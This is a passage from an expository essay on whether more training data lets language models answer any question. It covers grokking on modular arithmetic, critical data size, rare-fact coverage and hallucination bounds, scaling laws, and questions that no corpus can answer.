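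- **Using a property of a function.** Someone who knows that order doesn't matter in multiplication can get 7 × 8 from 8 × 7, even if no example has 7 in first place. Another such property is that some part of the input never affects the answer. Chang and colleagues also put here a modified network, designed by other researchers, that learns reversed facts from the forward ones.
- **Reusing the same operation.** In "Marie's mother's mother", both steps use the same relationship, so a fact learned in one position also helps in the other. In the random tasks the two steps have separate tables, and nothing carries over.

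Ordinary arithmetic has both kinds of regularity. Addition gives the same result in either order, and column addition repeats one small procedure for every digit. A network trained on sums can therefore add correctly well beyond the coverage of its examples, and if it does, it isn't working by substitution alone.

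## When more data turns stored answers into a rule

Researchers have watched small networks trained on sums switch from stored answers to a rule. The standard test is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. A sum that passes 112 starts again from 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, few enough to test a network on all of them.

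In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of these questions, about 3,800. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no sign that 5 comes after 4. It soon answered every training question correctly but still failed on the rest. Nothing seemed to change for thousands more passes through the same data. Then, after about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100 percent. Alethea Power and colleagues, who first reported this kind of late generalization, named it grokking.

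Like the network trained on binary sums, this one still had spare capacity. Even by the lower of the two capacity estimates given earlier, its roughly 227,000 parameters could store a table of all 12,769 answers twice over.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the parameters how the finished network adds:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle. In the simplest version, the number *a* becomes a turn through *a*/113 of the full circle.
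2. It combines the two turns into one. A turn of 100/113 followed by one of 50/113 ends at 37/113, because a full turn changes nothing.
3. It scores every possible answer *c* by how close its position is to the combined turn, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

The network stores each position as a sine and a cosine, so it can do the second step with the school formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. The score in the third step is a sum of terms of the form

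cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

each of which is largest when *c* is the right answer. Here *k* is the frequency, the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

With only one frequency, some answers would nearly tie. At frequency 14, two answers that are 8 apart land in almost the same spot, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one short of 113. At frequency 35, the same two answers are almost opposite each other.

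To check this account, the researchers removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five made its predictions much worse. Removing all the other frequencies cut the loss by 70 percent, so they had only been adding noise.

They also tracked the five frequencies through training. The network memorized its training answers in the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation procedure grew steadily, but the stored answers remained and accuracy on unseen questions stayed low. That accuracy jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the stored answers faded. The rule had been forming for thousands of passes, though accuracy alone would have made it seem to appear suddenly.

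The number of frequencies varies with the network's design and training settings, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on modular multiplication also learned a rule, which turns multiplication into addition much as a slide rule does. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5 on that clock. Multiplying directly gives 2 × 6 = 12, which is also 5.

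### Why the rule becomes cheaper

A network can change its method even after it answers every training question correctly. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed that this happens because of weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Training can still lower the loss by making right answers more confident, which takes larger parameters, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. Training therefore eventually favors the method that gives the most confidence for a given size of parameters.

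Each additional stored answer requires a table to have larger weights, while the rotation procedure needs weights of the same size for 3,000 sums as for 12,000. The table needs smaller weights than the procedure only until the number of examples reaches what Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Even above that size, the network memorizes first because it learns stored answers faster than it learns the procedure.

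In separate measurements, networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed larger parameter values as the dataset grew, while networks that used the rotation procedure did not.

The theory also predicted that a network that has already learned the rule should lose it if training continues on only a small part of its data. Nobody had reported this effect before, but it appeared in experiments. When the dataset was below a certain size, accuracy on sums outside it fell from perfect to almost zero. The smaller dataset contained no new sums, and the rule still gave the right answer to all of them, but storing the few remaining answers took smaller weights than keeping the rule. As predicted, the size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay.

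Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues therefore accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay, but weaker.

The long delay isn't essential either. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* compared how long small transformers take to learn modular division with how long they take to memorize the same amount of random data. Larger networks memorized faster, so they stored the answers first and found the rule later. Many smaller ones found the rule with no delay, even when they had room to store every answer. Grokking is therefore one especially visible case of a network learning a rule.

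### The critical data size

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained a one-layer transformer on different numbers of sums from the 113-hour clock. With 1,000 or 1,500 sums, it memorized them all but never reached 50 percent accuracy on the rest. With about 2,000, it memorized them within 500 steps and reached 100 percent accuracy on unseen sums after about 3,500. With more sums, it reached 100 percent on unseen sums after only about 500 steps, so it memorized and generalized at nearly the same time.

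The figure of 2,000 partly depends on how long the researchers kept training. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. Some stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before they generalized fully, and one settled at 83 percent accuracy.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how the waiting time depends on the amount of data by training networks simpler than transformers under 384 combinations of settings. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalized within 150,000 steps. In those runs, the time to generalization fell as *D*^(−2.04), where *D* is the share of all possible questions used for training. Doubling the data made generalization about four times faster, while doubling the network's width made it only 1.2 times faster. The fit accounts for 73 percent of the variation. All the runs used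 at least 30 percent of the possible questions, so the fit applies only to datasets well above the critical size.

In these runs, fewer than 60 percent of the networks generalized at a weight decay of 0.1, while nearly all did at 1.0 or more. Kataria conjectures that below about 1.0 the memorized solution is stable however long training lasts. This seems to conflict with the finding that the critical dataset size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay. The experiments can't settle the question, because weak weight decay also slows the change from memorizing to generalizing, and some of the networks that failed might have generalized after step 150,000.

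### What blending could do with the same sums

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved that blending needs far more data for this task. Their result covers kernel methods, which predict from weighted stored examples, when the measure of similarity is fixed in advance and treats all numbers alike. Such a measure depends on little more than whether two questions share a number. The sums 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 have the same answer but share no number, so the measure doesn't identify them as related. These methods therefore need at least a fixed fraction of all possible sums, however many hours the clock has.

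A network that learns its own features can need a smaller share of the sums as the clock gets larger. Mohamadi and colleagues showed that, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, about *p*^(5/3) of the *p*² sums on a clock with *p* hours are enough for a suitable two-layer network with small parameters. That is about a fifth of the sums for 113 hours and 1 percent for a million. They also found that networks behave like kernel methods with a fixed measure of similarity until they have fitted their training data, and only then start to change which inputs they treat as alike.

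There is a data-size threshold here, as the threshold claim requires. On the 113-hour clock, about 2,000 sums are enough to answer the other 10,769 because they make the network stop relying on stored answers. In the original argument, more data helps by supplying closer neighbors to interpolate between, but here the network stops interpolating at the threshold.

*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) shows that a kernel method, which always answers by computing a weighted sum over stored examples, can grok. The program fits the training sums, works out which combinations of inputs most affect its answers, changes its measure of similarity to emphasize them, and repeats the process. On a clock with 61 hours, its accuracy on unseen sums stayed near zero for the first several rounds, then climbed quickly to 100 percent.

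We could therefore say that the program never stopped interpolating. But Mallinar and colleagues also give theoretical evidence that the revised similarity measure makes it carry out the same rotation procedure that Nanda and colleagues found. The rule is in the similarity measure, as it was for the network that reduced every number to a single feature for being prime. Past the threshold, the program blends answers using a similarity measure that no one could have written down without already knowing how to add.

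### From known tasks to new ones

Something similar happens when a network has to work out a task from examples in its prompt. Suppose rents depend on eight features of an apartment, such as size and distance from the center, and each feature affects rent by a different amount in each city. The prompt lists some apartments in one city with their rents, and the network has to predict the rent of another apartment in that city. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on an abstract version of this problem, with up to 16 examples per prompt and random noise in the answers. They varied the number of "cities" in the training data.

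The network could solve the problem in two ways. It could store the price lists of all the cities it had trained on and blend them, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt better. At the experiment's noise level, the best blend gives each list a weight proportional to *e*^(−2*E*), where *E* is the sum of its squared errors on the examples. Or the network could calculate the prices from the examples alone. The best way to do that is ridge regression, which fits a formula to the examples while keeping the prices from growing too large.

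With few cities, the networks used the first method, which is interpolation in the broad sense. They did very well on known cities and badly on new ones. With more cities, their answers moved toward ridge regression, and the change became permanent somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 cities. Above that range, the networks solved new cities about as well as known ones, even though blending the stored lists would have given them a lower training loss.

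When the number of cities was below this threshold, more examples from the same cities made the networks blend more and do worse on new cities, whereas above it, more examples brought them closer to ridge regression. The effect of more data therefore depended on the variety of cities, which the threshold claim leaves out.

The threshold also rose slowly as the task got harder, roughly doubling each time the number of features doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. Blending stored price lists would require a number of lists that grows exponentially with the number of features, because of the curse of dimensionality.

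Later experiments suggest that a learned rule can be temporary. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied three tasks of this kind. With a moderate number of training tasks, networks first learned the general method, then gradually returned to blending known tasks as training continued. The researchers explain both changes as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Blending fits the training data better but is more complex, and the better fit matters more the longer training lasts. Networks returned to blending later when there were more tasks.

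Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers to predict sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before, according to a hidden table of probabilities. A network could recognize which of its training tables was in use, or it could count what had followed each symbol earlier in the sequence, which works for any table. The experiments gave evidence of two thresholds in the number of training tables. Below the lower threshold, networks learned to recognize tables. Between the two, they learned to count and later went back to recognizing tables. Above the upper one, they kept counting, apparently because they couldn't reliably store so many tables. Here, unlike on the 113-hour clock, a shortage of room does seem to make the rule last, as Gwern's account predicts.

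Repeated training can have the same effect on text. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), small language models that learned to fill in hidden characters first improved on new text and later began to copy their training text. The number of steps before copying began grew in proportion to the size of the training set.

### Do small tasks tell us about language?

All these tasks are artificial, and each has one short rule that answers every question. The clock task also has a finite set of questions, because the network has symbols for only 113 numbers and can't be given a question about 114. The rent problem, by contrast, allows infinitely many price lists.

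The sharp threshold disappeared when Zhu and colleagues tried real text. They trained a one-layer transformer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. As they used more of their 21,000 training reviews, accuracy on new reviews rose gradually from about 67 to 80 percent. On a larger collection of business reviews, using a tenth of the data lowered accuracy by only about 5 percent. They had to start the networks with parameters ten times the usual size to get any delay between memorizing and generalizing.

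We would expect this from the efficiency explanation. Varma and colleagues note that the explanation relies on there being nothing between an inefficient table of stored answers and an efficient rule. Judging a review involves many partial regularities, such as that "tedious" is usually a complaint, and each may become worth learning at a different amount of data. Many small thresholds would add up to a smooth curve. We would also see a smooth curve if the network were blending ever closer neighbors, so the explanation is hard to refute on ordinary text.

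Questions that combine two facts, such as where someone's mother was born, have a clearer rule, but real data may contain too few examples of it. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), networks in earlier experiments with artificial facts grokked such questions only when the training data contained more than about 5.4 combined facts for each individual fact. The same paper puts the ratio at about 0.5 for one collection of questions based on Wikipedia. In *Grokking in the Wild* (2025), researchers raised the ratio to 6.25 by adding facts, and the network then answered new combinations. It still failed when the facts had not appeared in any combination during training. The coverage thresholds in the previous section also suggest that existing text can contain too few examples for a network to learn a rule, even when one exists.

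The best evidence from a full-size language model is in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, by Li, Fan and Zhou (2025). They examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters that went through its training text roughly once. They counted a passage as memorized once the model's loss on it became and stayed low, and compared memorization with the model's scores on tests of mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. Different groups of passages reached a low loss at different times, and test scores on related questions improved later, so the whole model did not begin to generalize at once. Mathematics and programming required many more memorized passages than the other subjects.

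I would not put much weight on the delayed jumps they report for individual groups, because they grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, which builds a sharp rise into each group. A low loss also doesn't show that the model has stored a passage. Li and colleagues point out that the loss on some text can level off before the model has trained on it, so the model must already be generalizing in some sense.

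They also found something more informative in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The routes for different passages became more alike after the loss on those passages had leveled off. The model was apparently starting to use more of the same subnetworks for different texts, as we would expect if it were replacing separate memories with something more general. We can't tell from the routes whether those subnetworks had learned a rule.

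Some questions have no underlying rule, such as those about missing entries in the previous section's random tables. A list of people's birthplaces is less random, since a surname gives some clue to the country, but a model has to store most of it entry by entry.

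## Rare questions and the falling return on more text

A model that has to store birthplaces one by one can store only those in its corpus, and writers mention some people far more often than others. Many pages give Einstein's birthplace, while a village schoolteacher's may appear in only one local newspaper. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that a few items are very common, but the rare ones are so numerous that together they make up a sizeable share of the total.

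On the 113-hour clock, all 12,769 questions were equally likely. A corpus with ten times that many randomly chosen sums would leave out less than one question on average, so there is a clear corpus size at which even a lookup table could answer almost all of them. Heavy-tailed text has no such size, because each time the corpus grows, it adds some rare facts for the first time and still leaves out rarer ones.

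### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

The **missing mass** is the share of future questions that concern something absent from the training data. Dividing the number of items that occur exactly once in the data by the total number of items, counting repeats, gives an estimate of it. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

Suppose we hear ten questions about people's birthplaces. Four are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and three are about people who each come up only once. We estimate the chance that the next question is about someone new as 3/10, or about 30 percent. This works because, if we remove each question in turn, three of the ten are about someone who doesn't appear in the other nine.

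Ten questions give only a rough estimate. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, cite a proof that, for any distribution, the error with *n* items is usually at most about 1/√*n*, ignoring slower-growing factors. For a million items, that is about 0.1 percentage points.

We can also calculate how quickly the missing mass shrinks. Suppose that the *i*-th most common fact makes up a share *C*/*i*^1.5 of all statements, where *C* is about 0.38 so that the shares add up to 1. Then, in a corpus of *N* statements:

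1. The *i*-th fact occurs about *CN*/*i*^1.5 times.
2. This number falls below one at about rank (*CN*)^(2/3), so the corpus contains most facts above that rank and few of those far below it.
3. The shares of all the facts below rank *r* add up to about 2*C*/√*r*.
4. Putting the rank from step 2 into step 3 gives a missing mass proportional to *N*^(−1/3).

A more exact calculation gives 0.94 × *N*^(−1/3).

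| Statements in the corpus | Different facts | Facts that occur once | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 140 | 94 | 9.4% |
| 1 million | 14,000 | 9,400 | 0.94% |
| 1 billion | 1.4 million | 940,000 | 0.094% |

With an exponent of 1.5, halving the missing mass takes eight times as much text. About two-thirds of the different facts in the corpus occur only once, however large it grows. That exponent is only an illustration, and the numbers depend heavily on it. Halving the missing mass takes four times as much text with an exponent of 2, and 64 times as much with 1.2.

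The missing mass gives more weight to facts that people ask about more often. If questions follow the same distribution as the text, a lookup table made from a billion statements would answer almost every question people ask, though it would still lack infinitely many facts. The threshold claim covers every possible question, so it fails here unless the list of facts is finite. If the list ended at a million facts, there would be a threshold, but the rarest fact would occur only about once in 2.6 billion statements.

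### Guessing at facts seen once

A model can produce an answer even when its corpus doesn't contain one. If the answer is plausible but false, researchers call it a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a certain rate. Calibrated roughly means that statements the model produces with a given probability are true about that often.

Suppose that 20 percent of the birthdays in new text are absent from the corpus. If a model imitates the text well, about 20 percent of its statements about birthdays will also concern ones absent from the corpus. The corpus gives no basis for choosing among the 365 possible dates, so almost all of those statements will be false. The hallucination rate is therefore at least about as high as the missing mass, which we can estimate from the facts that appear exactly once in the corpus.

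*Innovation* (2026) points out, however, that the bound gives no information when the missing mass is smaller than an error term, which shrinks as the number of unseen but plausible statements grows. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for models to hallucinate on systematic facts, such as sums, where a model can learn the rule.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". They compared generating statements with a simpler task, in which a classifier sees a mixture of half true statements and half random errors and has to tell them apart. A language model can do this task too, if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Without prompts, the bound is

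error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − *V*/*E* − δ,

where *V* is the number of valid statements, *E* is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If the model rejects every birthday it hasn't seen, it misclassifies 20 percent of the true statements, or 10 percent of the mixture. Twice that is 20 percent. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* takes off only 0.3 percentage points.

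A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text. The bound therefore applies to a model that has just finished pretraining, and later training can teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to do this, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that scoring, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50 percent sure. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test that scores a wrong answer lower than an abstention.

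Models differ greatly in how often they abstain. In Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a test of 1,000 factual questions without search, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2 percent. After Epoch AI began telling models in August 2026 that wrong answers carried no penalty, the average share of questions they declined fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent. Abstaining makes a model more trustworthy but leaves the question unanswered, so it doesn't support the threshold claim.

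### What models recall of rare facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) is the classic measurement of how models handle rare facts. The researchers counted how many training documents were relevant to each question in a trivia test. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000. Each tenfold increase in documents added about ten percentage points. To check that the documents were the cause, the researchers deleted the relevant ones for some questions and retrained a model. Its accuracy dropped most on the questions that originally had many relevant documents.

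Newer models store much more. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. They first gave the model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the fact. They then asked four questions about each fact without the passage, two of them in reverse, and counted the fact as known only if the model usually got all four right. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 supplied 95 to 98 percent of the facts in their original context. But when they answered without reasoning first, they failed the second test on 25 to 33 percent of the facts.

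The models were only a few percentage points less likely to have stored rare facts than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. When they reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. The shortage of relevant documents that Kandpal and colleagues described may therefore affect whether models can recall a fact more than whether they store it, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Many facts are far more obscure, and we can infer little about them from this study.

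Tests that demand more complete knowledge show a larger shortfall. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sampled 200 people, places and other entities from each of three levels of popularity, measured by how many statements the database Wikidata holds about them. GPT-5.4's recall was 24 percent for the least popular group, 29 percent for the middle one and 39 percent for the most popular. In all three groups, 75 to 79 percent of its statements were correct. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts and separated complete answers from partial ones. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters answered an average of 5 percent of the questions completely, compared with 52 percent for the best open model with more than a trillion parameters.

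Search makes up for much of what a model can't recall. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores for models from 2025:

| Model | Test without search | Test with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns come from separate tests, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of search exactly. But the models' scores are much closer together with search than without it, as we would expect if search replaces some of the knowledge they would otherwise need to store. Search can still only find facts that someone has recorded.

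### How much more text lowers the loss

The loss on ordinary text also falls along a smooth slope. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, after training several hundred models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Their fitted formula is

loss = 1.69 + 406/*P*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. This loss uses natural logarithms, so 1 unit is about 1.44 bits.

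The constant, 1.69, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It corresponds to a perplexity of 5.4, which is the uncertainty of choosing among five to six equally likely next tokens. Much of this uncertainty exists because a writer can often continue a sentence in several equally good ways, rather than because the model lacks knowledge.

The last term depends on the amount of data. To halve it, *D*^0.28 must double, which takes about 12 times as much text (2^(1/0.28)). Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same experiments in 2024 and got an exponent of about 0.37, which lowers the factor to between 6 and 7. Both results are close to the factor of eight in the example of rare facts, but this is weak evidence that rare facts cause the slope, because the dimension of the data can also explain such exponents.

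For the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3, the data term is about 0.066, if the formula still holds so far beyond the original experiments. Halving it would take about 430 trillion tokens. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to have used all of it between 2026 and 2032.

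For rare facts, that stock is smaller than it sounds, because Villalobos and colleagues increased their estimate by a factor of two to five to account for training on the same text several times. Repetition may help a model remember a fact, but it adds no new ones, so it leaves the missing mass unchanged. New writing doesn't help much either. According to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast*, the director of Epoch AI said in 2024 that data on the internet was growing by about 7 percent a year. At that rate, the data would take 37 years to grow twelvefold.

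Developers can also improve the text they already have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of training methods and public text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. The 2025 text cut the computing power needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12, while the newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. They caution that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have room for lower-quality text.

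Another source is synthetic data, text that models generate for training. Patel and Han say that the leading laboratories use it widely, but they didn't test how well it extends a corpus. A model can reword a fact that appears only once, state it in reverse or work out thousands of new sums, which should help the next model recall facts and learn rules. But a model can't supply the schoolteacher's birthplace if no document it has access to mentions that birthplace.

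### The faster fall in loss during 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements showing that its models' loss had begun to fall much faster. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using such measurements to track progress across the industry. OpenAI tested the models on its own code, which they hadn't trained on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the reported figure, log-perplexity, is the average loss per token in natural logarithms. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These numbers are far below the scaling law's constant of 1.69, but that law was fitted to different text, and code is easier to predict.

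In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The scaling law describes what happens when developers add data or parameters without changing their methods, but OpenAI's figures compare models by date, and much else changed between them, so the faster fall doesn't show that extra text has become more valuable. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was then catching up by applying two years of research at once.

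The measurements may also be imperfect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new way of splitting text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o. That change came in 2024, so it could have hidden some earlier progress but can't by itself explain a fall that began in 2026. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, but doubts this.

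Loss is an incomplete guide to which questions a model can answer. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and o3, scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open reasoning models with the same loss still improve over time at about half the rate of the best open models.

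A model's loss can also fall without the model learning to answer rare questions, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on an obscure date, to which the model gives a probability of 1/365. Each of these tokens has a loss of 5.9, but together they add only 0.00006 to the average. If the model learned all of these dates, the improvement would be far too small to see in OpenAI's figures. The loss could fall from 0.91 to 0.76, a change 2,500 times as large, without the model learning any of them.

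## Questions that need new observations

A large enough corpus could include a fact that only one local newspaper printed, but many facts were never written down. If a man waiting for a train in 1900 tossed a coin and never mentioned the result, every book, letter and web page would read the same whether it landed heads or tails, so we could not learn the result from any amount of text.

### Two worlds, one corpus

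The main argument against the threshold claim generalizes this example:

1. Take two possible worlds in which people have written exactly the same text, but the right answer to some question differs.
2. A method that uses only the corpus receives the same input in both worlds.
3. It therefore gives the same answer in both or, if it picks at random, gives each answer with the same probability in both.
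4. So it can't be reliably right in both. If it answers "heads" with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* in one world and 1 − *q* in the other, which averages one half.

The argument applies equally to a lookup table, a nearest-neighbor model, a network that has learned a rule and a scholar who has read everything. It therefore counts against the threshold claim but is not evidence for or against the mechanism claim.

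Information theory has a more general version, the data processing inequality. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *C*) is the number of bits by which knowing *C* reduces our uncertainty about *A*, on average. Let *A* be the answer, *C* the corpus and *M* the model's output. If *A* can affect *M* only through *C*, then

*I*(*A*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *C*).

Processing can lose information about the answer but can't add any. For the coin, the right-hand side is zero.

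Real events often leave faint traces in text. The man may have bet on the toss, for example, and written a slightly gloomier letter home if he lost. With two equally likely outcomes, the best possible method is right with probability (1 + *T*)/2, where *T* measures how differently the two outcomes affect the text, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the text always reveals the outcome). If *T* is 0.1, even the best method is right only 55 percent of the time.

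Questions with many possible answers need more information. Suppose a question has 1,024 equally likely answers, so that picking the right one takes 10 bits, and the corpus supplies only 2 bits on average. Fano's inequality then implies that any method is wrong at least 70 percent of the time (1 − (2 + 1)/10 = 0.7).

More text helps only if it adds information about the answer. Another trillion tokens from people who never heard about the coin would add nothing, but one sentence from the man would answer the question. There is therefore no dataset size at which questions like this become answerable. Even a corpus of everything anyone could possibly write wouldn't help, because it would contain both "it was heads" and "it was tails", with nothing to show which was true.

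### Four kinds of question

How far the corpus can take a machine depends on the kind of question.

| Kind of question | Example | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in the text | Where was Einstein born? | Finding the passage |
| Derivable from the text by computation | Is this 300-digit number prime? | A suitable method and enough computing |
| Dependent on facts nobody recorded | How did the coin land? | A new observation, if it is still possible |
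| Part of a family that no algorithm decides | Will this program ever stop? | Sometimes a new argument, with no method that covers every case |

New mathematical proofs count as derivable because they follow from axioms published long ago. Many everyday facts are unrecorded, such as how deep the snow is on a mountain pass this morning or what is in the fridge of the person asking for a recipe. We can still observe these facts, unlike the coin toss.

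The best-known undecidable family is the halting problem, which goes back to work by Alan Turing in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever, but no program can determine which will happen for every program and input. To see why, suppose that such a program, *H*, existed. We could use it to write another program, *D*, which takes the text of any program and runs *H* to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If *H* outputs yes, *D* runs forever, and if *H* outputs no, *D* stops. When we give *D* its own text, it does the opposite of what *H* outputs, so *H* is wrong about *D*.

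A language model together with its stored corpus is also a program, so it must give a wrong answer or no answer about some program. Adding text to the corpus produces a different model, which fails on a different program.

Yet a finite table of correct answers exists for any finite set of programs. There are 2^100 − 1 programs of fewer than 100 bits, and each either halts or doesn't when started without input, so one of the possible yes/no tables is right about all of them. The table for a prime number also existed before anyone knew its contents, but we have a procedure for filling that one in. No procedure can fill in the halting table for every program length. If one could, we could find out whether any program halts on a given input by building the input into the program and looking up the result in a long enough table. Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every program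 and input.

A single number could replace the table, so the table's size isn't the main obstacle. If we knew how many of these programs stop, we could run them all side by side until that many had stopped, and we would know that the rest never will. That number takes at most 100 bits to write down, yet it is enough to answer about 10^30 questions. But no general procedure can find such numbers, and running the programs could take longer than any computer will last.

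People can still settle individual cases. Turing machines are a very simple kind of computer. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that if a Turing machine with two symbols and five internal states stops when started on a blank tape, it does so within 47,176,870 steps. The proof uses different arguments for different groups of machines.

So the halting problem is a weaker objection to the threshold claim than the coin is, because the text of a program determines whether it will stop, and no fact about the world is missing. If we limit the length of questions, as we did for lookup tables, a machine with all the right answers is possible in principle, although nobody has a general way to build it.

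### What existing text already contains

We often can't tell beforehand whether the text already determines an answer. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave an example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In Raynaud's syndrome, blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow in the cold, and the skin turns white and numb. Some medical papers linked the condition to thick blood, clumping platelets and narrowing vessels. Others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner, platelets less sticky and vessels less prone to narrow. The two groups rarely cited each other. Swanson, who had no laboratory, combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

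In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported a trial of fish oil in 32 patients with Raynaud's. Among patients with no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease didn't benefit.

Swanson's case supports the reply that text contains more than anyone has noticed, but it also supports the counterargument that some questions need new observations. The literature of 1986 contained a good hypothesis but not the answer. The same papers could have been published if fish oil thinned the blood too little to help with Raynaud's, so a trial was needed to find out whether it worked.

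A more decisive example came in October 2026, when Anthropic published *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*. Some widely used American encryption standards rely on elliptic curves, and each curve was computed from a published number called a seed. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some cryptographers worried that it had picked them to obtain curves with a secret weakness. An employee of the agency remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people looking for the source tested versions of that phrase. In less than half an hour, an internal Claude model found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the computer's clock. This leaves much less room for the agency to have picked seeds that gave weak curves. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer in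 2023, reproduced the result.

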